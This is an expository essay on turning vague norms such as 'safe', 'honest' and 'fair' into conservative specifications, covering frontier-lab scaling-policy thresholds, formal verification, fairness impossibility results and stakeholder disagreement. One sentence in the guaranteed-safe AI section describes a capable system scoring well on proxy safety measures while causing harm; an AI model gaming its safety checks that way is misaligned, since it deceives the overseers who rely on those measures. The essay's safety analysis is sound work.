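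Anthropic's policy at the time required stricter safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one. This applies default-deny to a whole model, since a doubtful case counts as dangerous. The downside was moderate, as Anthropic expected the safeguards to block some legitimate questions and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

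"Sufficiently far" describes a margin without giving its size. The first version of the policy, from 2023, specified a sixfold buffer in its testing method. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the company dropped the buffer in October 2024, partly because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict how large it should be. Bridge engineers can learn from earlier bridges that stood or fell, but nobody has a comparable record of models that passed a dangerous threshold.

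In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. According to Semafor, the new version replaced this binary trigger with more flexible responses.

The threshold under dispute in late 2026 concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under the current policy, one way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without such help. The doubling must plausibly be due in large part to automated research, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. If the baseline is a ninefold increase per year in effective scale (computing power multiplied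 by the efficiency of algorithms), doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase per year. The number 2 is exact, but "significant" and "plausible" have borderline cases. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

Outside reviewers also found it difficult to apply. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about these risks. The company had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports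 that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

METR also made its own estimate of more recent progress, which Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as roughly double the earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times that rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The interval alone supports only the weaker claim that nobody could rule this out.

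On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its forecasts for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on evidence from its existing models. A day earlier, it had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, because the document concerns a single model while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. Zinner also explains that expectations should count because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for them will act too late.

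Acting on a forecast provides a kind of safety margin in time, but outsiders can't easily check how large it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that the redactions covered forecasts for future models.

The 2025 wording would have made the forecast unnecessary, because with an estimated speed-up of 1.97 and a threshold of 2, Anthropic could hardly have claimed to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Under the 2026 wording, the company has to determine that it has met the threshold, so doubtful cases no longer count automatically. The consequences of meeting it have changed too. Anthropic now plans to log all critical development activity, use AI to search the logs for problems, and pursue ambitious security research. It also recommends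 stronger measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. A company can more easily declare a threshold met early if that doesn't oblige it to stop, but an early declaration then also protects people less.

### Norms that have no scale

A margin requires a measure of distance, and even the robot's rule has no natural one when speed and clearance both matter. If we measure in metres and metres per second, a ball of radius 0.1 treats ten centimetres of clearance as equivalent to 0.1 m/s. If we measure clearance in centimetres instead, the same radius allows for an error of only one millimetre in clearance. Somebody has to decide what difference in speed counts as equal to a given difference in clearance, because the norm doesn't specify this.

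It is harder to set a buffer zone for "Do not deceive". Suppose the robot's operator has an app that tells customers when to expect their parcels. Error in minutes is a reasonable scale for arrival times, and the app could stay well within the error people consider honest. But the operator might also advertise that "none of our robots has ever injured anyone" when the only injury involved a robot it had hired from another firm. That claim is true, so the size of its error doesn't measure how misleading it is.

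Similarity in wording is not a sound basis for a safety margin between honest statements and lies. "Your parcel has left the depot" and "your parcel has not left the depot" differ by one word, but if one is honest, the other is a lie. Two honest answers, meanwhile, may have hardly a word in common.

The author may not know which direction is safer. The robot can usually make a pass safer by slowing down, but a speaker may deceive by leaving something out or bury the important fact by saying more.

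Some comparisons are still possible without a scale. Other things being equal, quoting a price with every fee included is more open than quoting it with the fees left out. If the less open version is clearly honest, so is the more open one, because every reasonable sharpening of "honest" should preserve that ordering. This penumbral connection lets an author extend the clear cases without measuring anything. But an author can't use it to rank a misleading chart against a missing footnote, so many messages will remain unclassified.

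Another approach is to show a message to people and count how many find it deceptive. The count measures agreement among those people, not how far the message is from deception. It also needs its own margin for sampling error. If 100 randomly chosen customers all call a message honest, the share of all customers who would find it deceptive could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. And if the message misleads only people who don't read English well, a panel of fluent readers will miss the problem, however large the panel is.

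Engineers also have methods that don't depend on distance. Hansson describes inherently safe design, which removes a hazard instead of keeping away from it, for example by using fireproof materials. A company could remove the incentive to mislead customers by no longer paying its sales staff, or rewarding its sales software, for contracts that customers cancel within a month. Hansson also recommends several independent barriers, so that one still works if another fails. The Titanic's builders trusted its watertight compartments and provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board. A company that checks its messages for deception should also let customers cancel and get their money back, because some misleading messages will pass the check.

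## Verifying a system against every sharpening

When an author can write a norm's sharpenings as formulas, a proof can cover everything the system might do, including situations nobody has tested. For a conservative specification, the proof has to show that all of the system's possible behaviour lies in the clearly permitted region. That region contains exactly what every admissible sharpening permits, so the proof can equally well show that the system satisfies each sharpening in turn:

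for every behaviour b and every sharpening s, b satisfies s.

Both halves of this claim begin with "every", so their order doesn't matter, and an engineer can check the sharpenings one at a time. A failed proof usually produces a specific behaviour and the sharpening that forbids it. The delivery robot needs only two proofs, for v ≤ d and v ≤ 1.0, because every other limit in its two families is more lenient than one of these.

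### Formulas with unsettled parts

Checking sharpenings one at a time gets harder when a norm combines several vague conditions. Suppose a city lets robots use a street under this rule:

(the street is crowded and the robot has a bell) or (the street is not crowded and the robot has a light).

The robot has both a bell and a light, and the street is a borderline case of "crowded". In the strong Kleene tables, each half of the rule joins an indefinite part to a true one, so both halves are indefinite, and so is the whole rule. The other method checks the rule under every completion, meaning every way of settling the indefinite parts. The rule is true whether or not the street counts as crowded, so the robot complies. Kleene evaluation does not give this result because it leaves "crowded or not crowded" indefinite.

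The city could have written the rule differently:

(the street is not crowded or the robot has a bell) and (the street is crowded or the robot has a light).

The two versions are equivalent in ordinary logic, but Kleene evaluation makes the second one true, because an "or" is true whenever one of its parts is. Kleene evaluation may therefore give different answers for different drafts of the same rule.

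Kleene evaluation goes through the formula once, whereas trying every completion takes 2ⁿ steps for n unsettled conditions, or about a billion for 30. There are cleverer methods, but if every condition is unsettled, the question is whether the formula is a tautology, which is coNP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but nobody knows a method that quickly rules out counterexamples for every formula. Solvers can still handle many of the large formulas that engineers write.

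A Kleene "true" is always safe to rely on. The proof builds up from the simplest parts of a formula:

1. A simple condition that is already true or false keeps that value in every completion, because completing only fills in what was indefinite.
2. "Not A" is true only if A is false. If A is false in every completion, "not A" is true in every completion. The same holds with true and false exchanged.
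3. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true. If both are true in every completion, so is the whole. It is false if one part is false, and that part then makes it false in every completion.
4. "Or" works like "and" with true and false exchanged.

A tool can therefore try Kleene evaluation first and use the slower method only if the answer is indefinite. In *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, Godefroid recommends this order for checking programs.

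Some completions, such as one that makes 0.8 m/s safe and 0.7 m/s unsafe, match no admissible sharpening. The author can exclude these by adding the penumbral connections as premises and asking a solver whether the premises imply the formula. *Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions* uses a similar procedure, which it calls "supervaluational semantics", to analyse how programs store data. The solver checks whether a description of the possible data structures implies a statement or its negation, and returns ½ if it implies neither. Omitting a penumbral connection may stop the tool from proving something true, but it won't make the tool approve anything that an admissible sharpening forbids.

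### Partial models of programs

Engineers often describe a program's behaviour over time as a set of states with transitions between them. Model checking tests whether such a model satisfies a formula like "whenever the robot is beside someone, its speed is safe". Bruns and Godefroid's *Generalized Model Checking* studies partial models, in which a condition can be true, false or unknown in each state.

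The Kleene-style answer takes only two ordinary checks. The tool first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to simple conditions, then treats "safe" and "not safe" as separate labels. A pessimistic check counts every unknown label as false, so a formula that passes it is true. An optimistic check counts every unknown label as true, so a formula that fails it is false. In a borderline state, the pessimistic check counts both "safe" and "not safe" as false, so it can't confirm "safe or not safe".

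Bruns and Godefroid therefore introduced a "thorough" semantics, in which a formula's value is "unknown" only if some completion of the model satisfies the formula and another violates it. To compute the value, a tool checks whether at least one completion satisfies the formula and, if necessary, whether at least one satisfies its negation. Each check is an instance of what they call the generalized model-checking problem.

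Godefroid and Piterman, in *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited*, give an example with two whole numbers, x and y. In its second step, a program sets x to 2·f(x) and y to f(y), where f is an unknown function. The requirement is that y is odd after this step and that, at every step, x is odd or y is even. No choice of f can satisfy this, because x is even after the second step whatever f is, so y would have to be both odd and even. The Kleene-style check still returns "unknown" because whether y is odd depends on f.

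The thorough answer can cost far more. Godefroid gives these worst-case costs as the formula gets longer:

| Logic | Kleene-style check | Finding out whether some completion satisfies the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | linear | NP-complete |
| Modal logic, for claims about the next states | linear | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL, for claims about branching futures | linear | EXPTIME-complete |
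| LTL, for claims about each run of the program | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE problems need a manageable amount of memory but may take a very long time. EXPTIME allows time that grows like 2ⁿ, and 2EXPTIME allows time that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5, these values are 32 and about 4.3 billion.

The last entry corrects a mistake by Bruns and Godefroid, who put the LTL problem in EXPTIME in 2000. Godefroid and Piterman found that the proof relied on an automaton that could not track several possible completions at once. They also showed that the running time grows with the model's size as a polynomial whose degree depends on the formula, not always quadratically as the earlier paper had claimed. For safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, it grows linearly with the model's size. If models are compared only by their individual runs, and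 not by how the runs branch, the LTL problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete, which still requires a great deal of computation.

A conservative specification mostly avoids these difficulties. It requires only that *every* completion satisfy the formula, and for LTL, Godefroid and Piterman describe how to establish this with one ordinary check. The tool builds a model that includes every way of filling in the unknown labels and tests whether all its runs satisfy the formula. If the check fails, default-deny rejects the system. The harder problem arises only if someone also wants to know whether the system is a borderline case or clearly violates the norm.

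For a vague word, filling in each label separately can cause false alarms. Suppose the robot passes two people at 0.8 m/s with half a metre of clearance, and a norm of equal treatment requires that both passes be safe or neither. Under every sharpening, the two passes are either both safe or both unsafe, so the robot complies. But the combined model also includes a run in which the first pass counts as safe and the second doesn't. The engineer can prevent this by making k a variable that is set at the start of a run and never changes, so that "safe" has the same meaning throughout each completion.

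### Checking a sample of sharpenings

If there are too many sharpenings to check and no strictest ones to single out, an engineer might test a random sample. The scenario approach, which the control engineers Calafiore and Campi introduced in 2005, uses such a sample to design a system. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) describes how the engineer draws independent samples from the set of uncertain requirements and finds the best design that satisfies every sampled requirement. The problem must be convex, which means roughly that a design halfway between two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Choosing a speed limit meets this condition, but choosing a side on which to pass someone doesn't, because a path halfway between left and right would hit the person.

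Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2012), in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*, explain that the theory links the number of samples to the probability of violating a requirement. One sufficient number is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m),

where m is the number of design variables, ε is the share of requirements the design may violate, and β is the chance that the sample is misleading and the design violates more than that. Suppose an operator is choosing speed limits for ten types of street, accepts 5% violation and wants confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. The bound is 40 × (13.8 + 10), or about 953 samples. This number doesn't depend on how many sharpenings there are, even if there are infinitely many.

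Checking a finished design takes fewer samples because nobody has fitted the design to them. A design that violates more than 5% of the sharpenings would pass N random checks with probability below 0.95ᴺ, which falls under one in a million at N = 270.

For vague norms, the phrase "5% of the sharpenings" is a problem because it presupposes a probability distribution, which admissibility doesn't supply. As with majority rule, the result depends on how the sharpenings are weighted. At half a metre, a limit of 0.525 m/s violates 5% of the clearance rules if every value of k counts equally, but nearly 10% if every value of 1/k does. The care-home residents' limit of 0.3 m/s is a single sharpening. If it had a weight of one in a thousand, a sample of 953 would miss it 39% of the time, and a design that ignored it could still meet the 5% guarantee.

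Random sampling is still a quick way to look for mistakes. If one sampled sharpening forbids something the robot does, the robot fails the conservative test, whatever distribution the samples were drawn from. A sample with no failures doesn't prove that the robot satisfies every sharpening.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and unclear terms

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a research programme that aims to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three components. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both. The paper allows a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them. With a set, the verifier can check that the system satisfies every specification, without anyone having to choose the weights that a distribution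 requires.

The paper calls "harm" a vague predicate because people dispute its edge cases. It suggests, among other options, using "conservative" predicates, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, a designer might require that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. The paper also warns against measures that only correlate with safety in normal situations, since a capable system may find ways to score well on them while causing harm. A sufficient condition can't fail this way, but a system with no incentive to influence the world would also have little reason to do useful work, such as delivering parcels.

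*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers competing theories, each of which gives a probability of harm. A verifier can block an action if a cautious upper bound on this probability is too high. The method works with any yes-or-no definition of harm, so different theories could set the boundary of harm in different places. Observations shift weight between the theories, which suits questions of fact but not borderline cases.

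In *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), Acar and Goldweber of Amazon apply the conservative idea to written security rules, such as "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A language model generates several formulas for the rule, and a solver arranges them from strict to lenient. Starting from the strictest, the method moves to a more lenient formula only if a language model judges that the extra cases it admits satisfy the rule.

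Suppose the company requires two independent layers of protection. One candidate formula requires a certificate exchange and a signed token, another requires certificates and an approved network address, and a third requires only certificates. The method accepts the first two and stops before the third, so it enforces the rule that at least one of the first two must hold. It also produces a formula, which the researchers call the ambiguity residue, for the cases it couldn't settle. Based on the residue here, one could ask the client whether the second layer must be a token or an approved address, or whether any independent layer would do.

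The researchers tested the method on 64 rules for Amazon's cloud services. For 44 of them, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. An expert judged the choices for the other 20:

| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step search | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Formula that the model proposed most often | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
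| Model picks the most consistent formula | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Model judges each formula separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row uses the same language model as the first, so the improvement comes from asking about the difference between two formulas instead of comparing a whole formula with an English sentence. In a larger test with 152 rules, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices. There may have been more, because they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

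Acar and Goldweber assume that each rule has one correct formalization in its context. A vague norm has many correct formalizations, but the method can still be conservative if the model approves a step only when the extra cases are acceptable on every sharpening. In the 20-case test, the model answered each question five times and a majority was enough. Requiring all five answers to agree would fit a vague norm better, and the model gave the same answer all five times on 86% of the questions.

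If formulas translated from the same requirement aren't equivalent, the requirement probably has more than one plausible reading. Hall and Eiers (2026) check for this in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* by having a language model translate each safety requirement for dialysis machines several times and using a solver to test whether the translations are equivalent.

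Writing the specification is still the main obstacle to verifying AI agents. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published from 2022 to 2026 and found no system that gave formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

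### What the proof leaves open

One proof might show that the robot's software never breaks v ≤ min(d, 1.0) in the modelled world, and a second can show that obeying this formula satisfies every sharpening on the author's list. Neither can show that the list includes every admissible sharpening, or that speed and clearance are all that matters to the person being passed.

A proof can also succeed only because its premises contradict each other. One engineer might add the premise that a slower pass is always at least as safe as a faster one. Another, worried about robots blocking the pavement, might add that 0.3 m/s is safe and 0.1 m/s isn't. Before anyone relies on a result, the tool should confirm that at least one sharpening satisfies all the premises.

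Evidence that the formula fits the norm has to come from cases. Acar and Goldweber's expert could test cloud configurations by deploying them and seeing which ones Amazon's systems accepted. No such test exists for "safe", but the robot's author can stage passes at the fastest speeds the formula allows and ask pedestrians, including the care-home residents, whether any are unsafe. The proof makes this easier because people can judge the passes without understanding the software.

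## When stakeholders' sharpenings leave little or nothing in common

Pedestrians who watch the robot's staged passes may disagree about which ones are unsafe. One way to respect all their judgments is to treat each person or group as having their own sharpening of "safe" and to permit only what everyone accepts. But the set of sharpenings then grows with the number of people, and there may be nothing they all accept.

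### How quickly the common ground shrinks

Suppose each person rejects 5% of the things a system might do, and that their rejections are independent, so knowing what one person rejects doesn't help predict what another rejects. Each person then removes 5% of whatever the others have left, so n people leave a share of 0.95ⁿ, which is about 36% for 20 people and 0.6% for 100.

Real rejections are correlated, because people have similar bodies, live under the same laws and mostly fear the same things. If all 100 people rejected the same 5%, 95% would remain, but if 20 people each rejected a different 5%, nothing would remain. The number of people therefore matters less than whether newcomers have new kinds of objections. Another hundred pedestrians who want a limit of 1.0 m/s would leave the robot's rule as it is, but one care home that wants 0.3 m/s would change it a great deal.

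Recent data give some idea of how much people disagree about AI responses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of contested prompts with people's rankings of AI models' responses. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) analyses 319 cases from that set, in which annotators ranked four responses to an ethical question and could flag any of them as unacceptable. In 175 cases (55%), at least one response drew no flags. In the other 144, every response was flagged by at least one annotator. Everyday requests would probably cause less disagreement than these prompts, and a fifth response might have satisfied everyone. But flagging was optional, so some annotators may have objected to responses they didn't flag.

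People also change their minds. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two surveys about seven uses of AI, such as detecting fake news and setting insurance premiums. On average, the share of people who called a use "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% before the boom to 30% after it. A specification that everyone accepted at the time of the first survey might no longer have had everyone's support by the second.

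### Why agreement in pairs is not enough

An author who can't bring all the groups together might ask them to meet in pairs. If every pair finds something that both accept, then all of them could agree when the choice is a single speed, but not always for other choices. If every two groups' speed ranges overlap, no group's minimum is above another's maximum, so some speed suits everyone.

The conclusion can fail when there is more than one quantity to settle. Suppose a city has to divide its robot traffic among three streets, and the residents of each street want none of it on their own street. Any two groups can agree to send all the robots down the third street. But no division satisfies all three groups, because every robot has to use one of the streets.

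On a graph, the possible divisions of traffic among the three streets fill a triangle. At each corner, all the traffic is on one street, and each side contains the divisions that leave one street with no traffic. Any two sides meet at a corner, but no point lies on all three.

Eduard Helly gave the exact condition in a 1913 theorem about convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. *Helly's Theorem* (Amenta, De Loera and Soberón, 2015) states it for d dimensions: if every d + 1 sets in a finite family of convex sets have a point in common, then all the sets do. The divisions of traffic have two dimensions, since any two streets' shares determine the third, so the city has to check groups in threes. For a rule with ten adjustable quantities, it would have to check every combination of eleven groups. If the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the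 number of robots on each street, each combination must contain 2ᵈ groups, or 1,024 for ten quantities.

Agreement between every pair of groups does guarantee that all the groups have something in common if each group sets a separate minimum and maximum for each quantity and the quantities can vary freely. The three streets don't meet these conditions, because traffic that avoids one has to use another. Groups that make trade-offs, such as pedestrians who accept faster robots at a greater clearance, don't meet them either.

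### Three definitions of "fair" that cannot all hold

For the norm "treat applicants fairly", three reasonable sharpenings can be enough to leave nothing in common. Suppose a lender uses a tool that flags applicants who seem likely to default. In the north of the city, half of all applicants would default, and in the south a fifth would. These shares are the two groups' base rates. People might say that the tool is fair only if it has:

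- equal precision, the share of flagged applicants who would in fact default;
- equal miss rates, the share of defaulters whom the tool fails to flag;
- equal false-positive rates, the share of reliable applicants whom the tool wrongly flags.

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the base rate p ties these quantities together:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

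Suppose the tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both the north and the south. Of 1,000 northern applicants, 500 would default, and the tool catches 400 of them. At that precision, it also flags 100 of the 500 reliable applicants, or 20%. Of 1,000 southern applicants, 200 would default, and the tool catches 160 of them. It also flags 40 of the 800 reliable applicants, or 5%. A reliable applicant is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the north as in the south.

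The lender could equalize the false-positive rates, but only by making something else unequal:

| What the lender keeps equal | Precision (north, south) | Miss rate (north, south) | False-positive rate (north, south) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | 80%, 80% | 80%, 20% | 5%, 5% |
| Miss rate and false-positive rate | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |

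The lender would get the middle row by ignoring a random three quarters of its northern flags, and the last row by wrongly flagging another 120 reliable people in the south. As with the three streets, any two of the demands are compatible, but all three together are not.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They require calibration, which means that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% do default, and likewise for every other score. They also require that defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and that reliable people do too. A short argument shows why these conditions conflict:

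1. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of reliable people, in both groups.
2. In a group with base rate p, the average score of all members is px + (1 − p)y.
3. Calibration makes that average equal to p, so p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y.
4. If x = 1 and y = 0, prediction is perfect and the equation holds for every p. Otherwise, it holds for only one value of p, so both groups must have the same base rate.

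This conflict was behind a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In the data Chouldechova examined, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Among those who did not, the tool had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as high-risk. Journalists at ProPublica called the tool biased because its errors were unequal, while its defenders replied that a given score corresponded to much the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. The two sides were applying different sharpenings of "fair". The lender or the court can't avoid the problem by dropping the tool, because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, human decision-makers face the same trade-offs.

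Small differences may be tolerable, however. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell and Bynum, 2023) found that many models satisfy all three demands within a small margin of error, even when base rates differ moderately. For example, if the base rates are 50% and 40%, the equal precision and miss rates used above give false-positive rates of 20% and 13.3%. If precision in the group with the lower base rate falls from 80% to 75%, its false-positive rate rises to 17.8%, which many people would call close enough to 20%. If that group's base rate is 20% instead, the same change raises its false-positive rate only from 5% to 6.7%, still far below the other group's 20%. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that when people change their behaviour in response to the rule, a well-chosen rule can equalize both precision and error rates. But behaviour may take years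 to change, and the lender has to decide about applicants now.

### What it costs to reach agreement

Perhaps the groups would agree if they talked for long enough. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much talking that could take. In his model, N agents, who may be people or AI systems, start with different beliefs and exchange messages about M objectives. They finish when, with high probability, their estimates for each objective differ by at most ε. In the worst case, whatever method they use, the number of bits they exchange grows at least as fast as

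M·N²·log(1/ε).

Going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies this bound by 100, and doubling the number of objectives doubles it. Greater exactness is cheap by comparison, since cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the bound. For one class of methods, in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, Nayebi proves a higher bound:

M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)).

D is the number of situations the agents have to consider, and ν measures how far apart their beliefs were at the start. Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible in the model, but his upper bound on the number of messages includes a term in N⁷, so doubling the number of agents multiplies that term by 128.

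These are worst cases, and many real groups will need far less. But the model is optimistic, because its agents are rational and honest and differ only in their beliefs about how well a situation meets an objective. The care-home residents and the robot's operator also differ about values, and the model doesn't guarantee that more talk would end such a disagreement. Nayebi recommends seeking consensus on a small list of values, which is also good advice for anyone writing a specification.

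Finding one option that everyone accepts is easier than making everyone's opinions match. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) describes a method that proposes an option, asks each person for a yes or a no, and investigates someone's limits in detail only after that person says no. The method either finds an acceptable option or proves that the menu contains none, in which case the norm's author knows to add options instead of continuing to search.

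### Requiring less than unanimity

If the available options can't be improved, somebody has to give up part of what they asked for. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that people should then ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs.

The author could require approval from 95% of people instead of all of them. One mistaken or malicious person could then no longer stop the robot, though the author would lose the logical guarantees that single out unanimity. Even a supermajority may be out of reach. Berg, Norine and colleagues (2008), in *Voting in agreeable societies*, consider voters who each accept a range of positions on a line. If at least two of any three voters can agree on something, then some position has the approval of half the voters, but possibly no more. For rules with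 d adjustable quantities, *Helly-Type Theorems in Property Testing* (2013) gives a related result. If a share α of all combinations of d + 1 people can agree on something, some option is acceptable to at least a share

1 − (1 − α)^(1/(d+1))

of everyone. With two quantities, agreement in 90% of all groups of three guarantees an option that only 54% accept.

A supermajority can also ignore the people most at risk. If 30 care-home residents live in a town of 1,000, the other 97% can approve a speed that all 30 residents consider dangerous. Dong and colleagues suggest giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size, so that a group with 3% of the votes can rule out the 3% of options it likes least. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that a larger veto could leave no options at all. In 50 of the 319 CoVal cases, majority approval let through at least one response that this veto would have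 blocked. But in 52 cases the veto let through a response that fewer than half the annotators approved. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version that gives objectors more power as support for an option falls, and never accepts an option without majority approval.

None of this would help the residents much. If the options are all speeds up to 1.0 m/s, a 3% veto lets them block speeds above 0.97 m/s, but they want a limit of 0.3 m/s. If the operator added speeds up to 2 m/s to the ballot, the same veto would block only speeds above 1.94 m/s.

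For a single speed limit, dropping extreme sharpenings can amount to outvoting the people who hold them, though it seems gentler. If the author discards the strictest 5% of people's limits, the robot gets the speed that 95% of people approve, and the residents' limit is lost. Judging limits by the reasons for them, rather than by how many people hold them, would keep the residents' limit. But it doesn't help when the conflicting sharpenings are all reasonable, as with the lender's tool.

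### Compromise and overlapping consensus

Groups can also bargain. Suppose the residents of each of the three streets would accept up to 40% of the robots. No street can take all the traffic, but sending a third down each street now satisfies everyone. Choo and colleagues give a similar example in which three people can't agree on any of three options, but all of them accept a lottery that picks the options with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%.

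A lottery works only if people care about averages. They probably do for traffic and noise, but a parent who thinks it wrong for a robot to pass a child at 3 m/s won't accept it on one pass in ten. A lottery would also remove the guarantee that makes a specification conservative, because some of the robot's acts would be unsafe on at least one sharpening.

Groups can trade concessions on different matters too. The residents might accept 0.5 m/s if no robots come past between nine and noon. Such bargains can leave everyone better off, but they favour whoever can most easily do without a deal. If the procedure gives more weight to people with more at stake, people have a reason to exaggerate their stake, as *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) warns. Residents who accept a bargain may still believe 0.5 m/s is unsafe.

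In an overlapping consensus, people agree on a policy but disagree about the reasons for it, so no one has to act against their own view. For example, parents may want robots to stop at school gates for the children's sake, and the operator may want it because collisions are expensive. Bales and Gabriel (2026), in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, hope for something similar among people who disagree about whether AI systems are conscious. They think public deliberation could discover or construct such agreement, but admit that it is slow and hard to sustain.

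Deliberation's main advantage over a vote is that it can reveal options nobody had proposed. But it may produce agreement only on easy questions, and then someone else, often the company that organized the discussion, must decide the rest. When OpenAI asked over 1,000 people about its Model Spec in 2025, their preferences matched the document in many cases. Where they didn't, the company adopted some changes, deferred others and set some aside.

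### Different rules for different communities

All of these methods are meant to find one rule that covers everyone. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, think this is often a mistake. They argue that moral disagreements can last indefinitely, even among reasonable, well-informed people, and that societies hold together through courts, customs and compromise rather than shared values. An AI system that has to suit every setting becomes, in their words, "appropriately bland for the least forgiving setting". A comedy-writing assistant, for example, would have to be as careful as one that gives technical support to a company's customers.

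One proposal is to give AI systems more information about their surroundings, let communities shape the rules of the systems they use, update those rules continually, and divide authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators. The company that provides the underlying model would keep some basic safeguards in place everywhere.

Setting a separate speed limit for each part of the route can save a lot of time. Suppose the robot's route is one kilometre long and passes the care home for 50 metres. If the residents' limit of 0.3 m/s applies to the whole route, the trip takes about 56 minutes. If it applies only to those 50 metres and the robot travels at 1.0 m/s elsewhere, the trip takes about 19 minutes. The rule for each part can still be conservative, because the robot obeys every sharpening held by the people there.

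But the residents also go shopping, and on the high street the robots will pass them at a speed they consider unsafe. The city has to decide where each community begins and who speaks for it, and a minority can lose out within a community just as it can within a city. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that communities' norms often affect outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They also acknowledge that a system needs personal information to know which setting it is in, which threatens privacy. Local rules are least suitable for norms like "treat applicants fairly", because two people with identical records could get different decisions on opposite sides of a boundary.

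A chatbot can sometimes satisfy several views without dividing people into groups. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes "Overton pluralism", in which a model presents a range of reasonable answers, and "steerable pluralism", in which users can direct it towards a particular view. Both suit questions that people ask for themselves. But a delivery robot has to pass everyone on the pavement at a single speed, and the customer who ordered the parcel shouldn't choose that speed.

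### Whether everyone should have a veto

The usual objection to unanimity is that it gives everyone a veto and so favours whatever already exists. If 1,000 people each have an independent 99.9% chance of approving a change, the chance that all of them approve is only 37%. If the change would replace diesel vans with delivery robots, a single refusal keeps the vans, even though they may be more dangerous and never had unanimous approval themselves. So refusing is not neutral, just as the robot could break its own norm by standing still.

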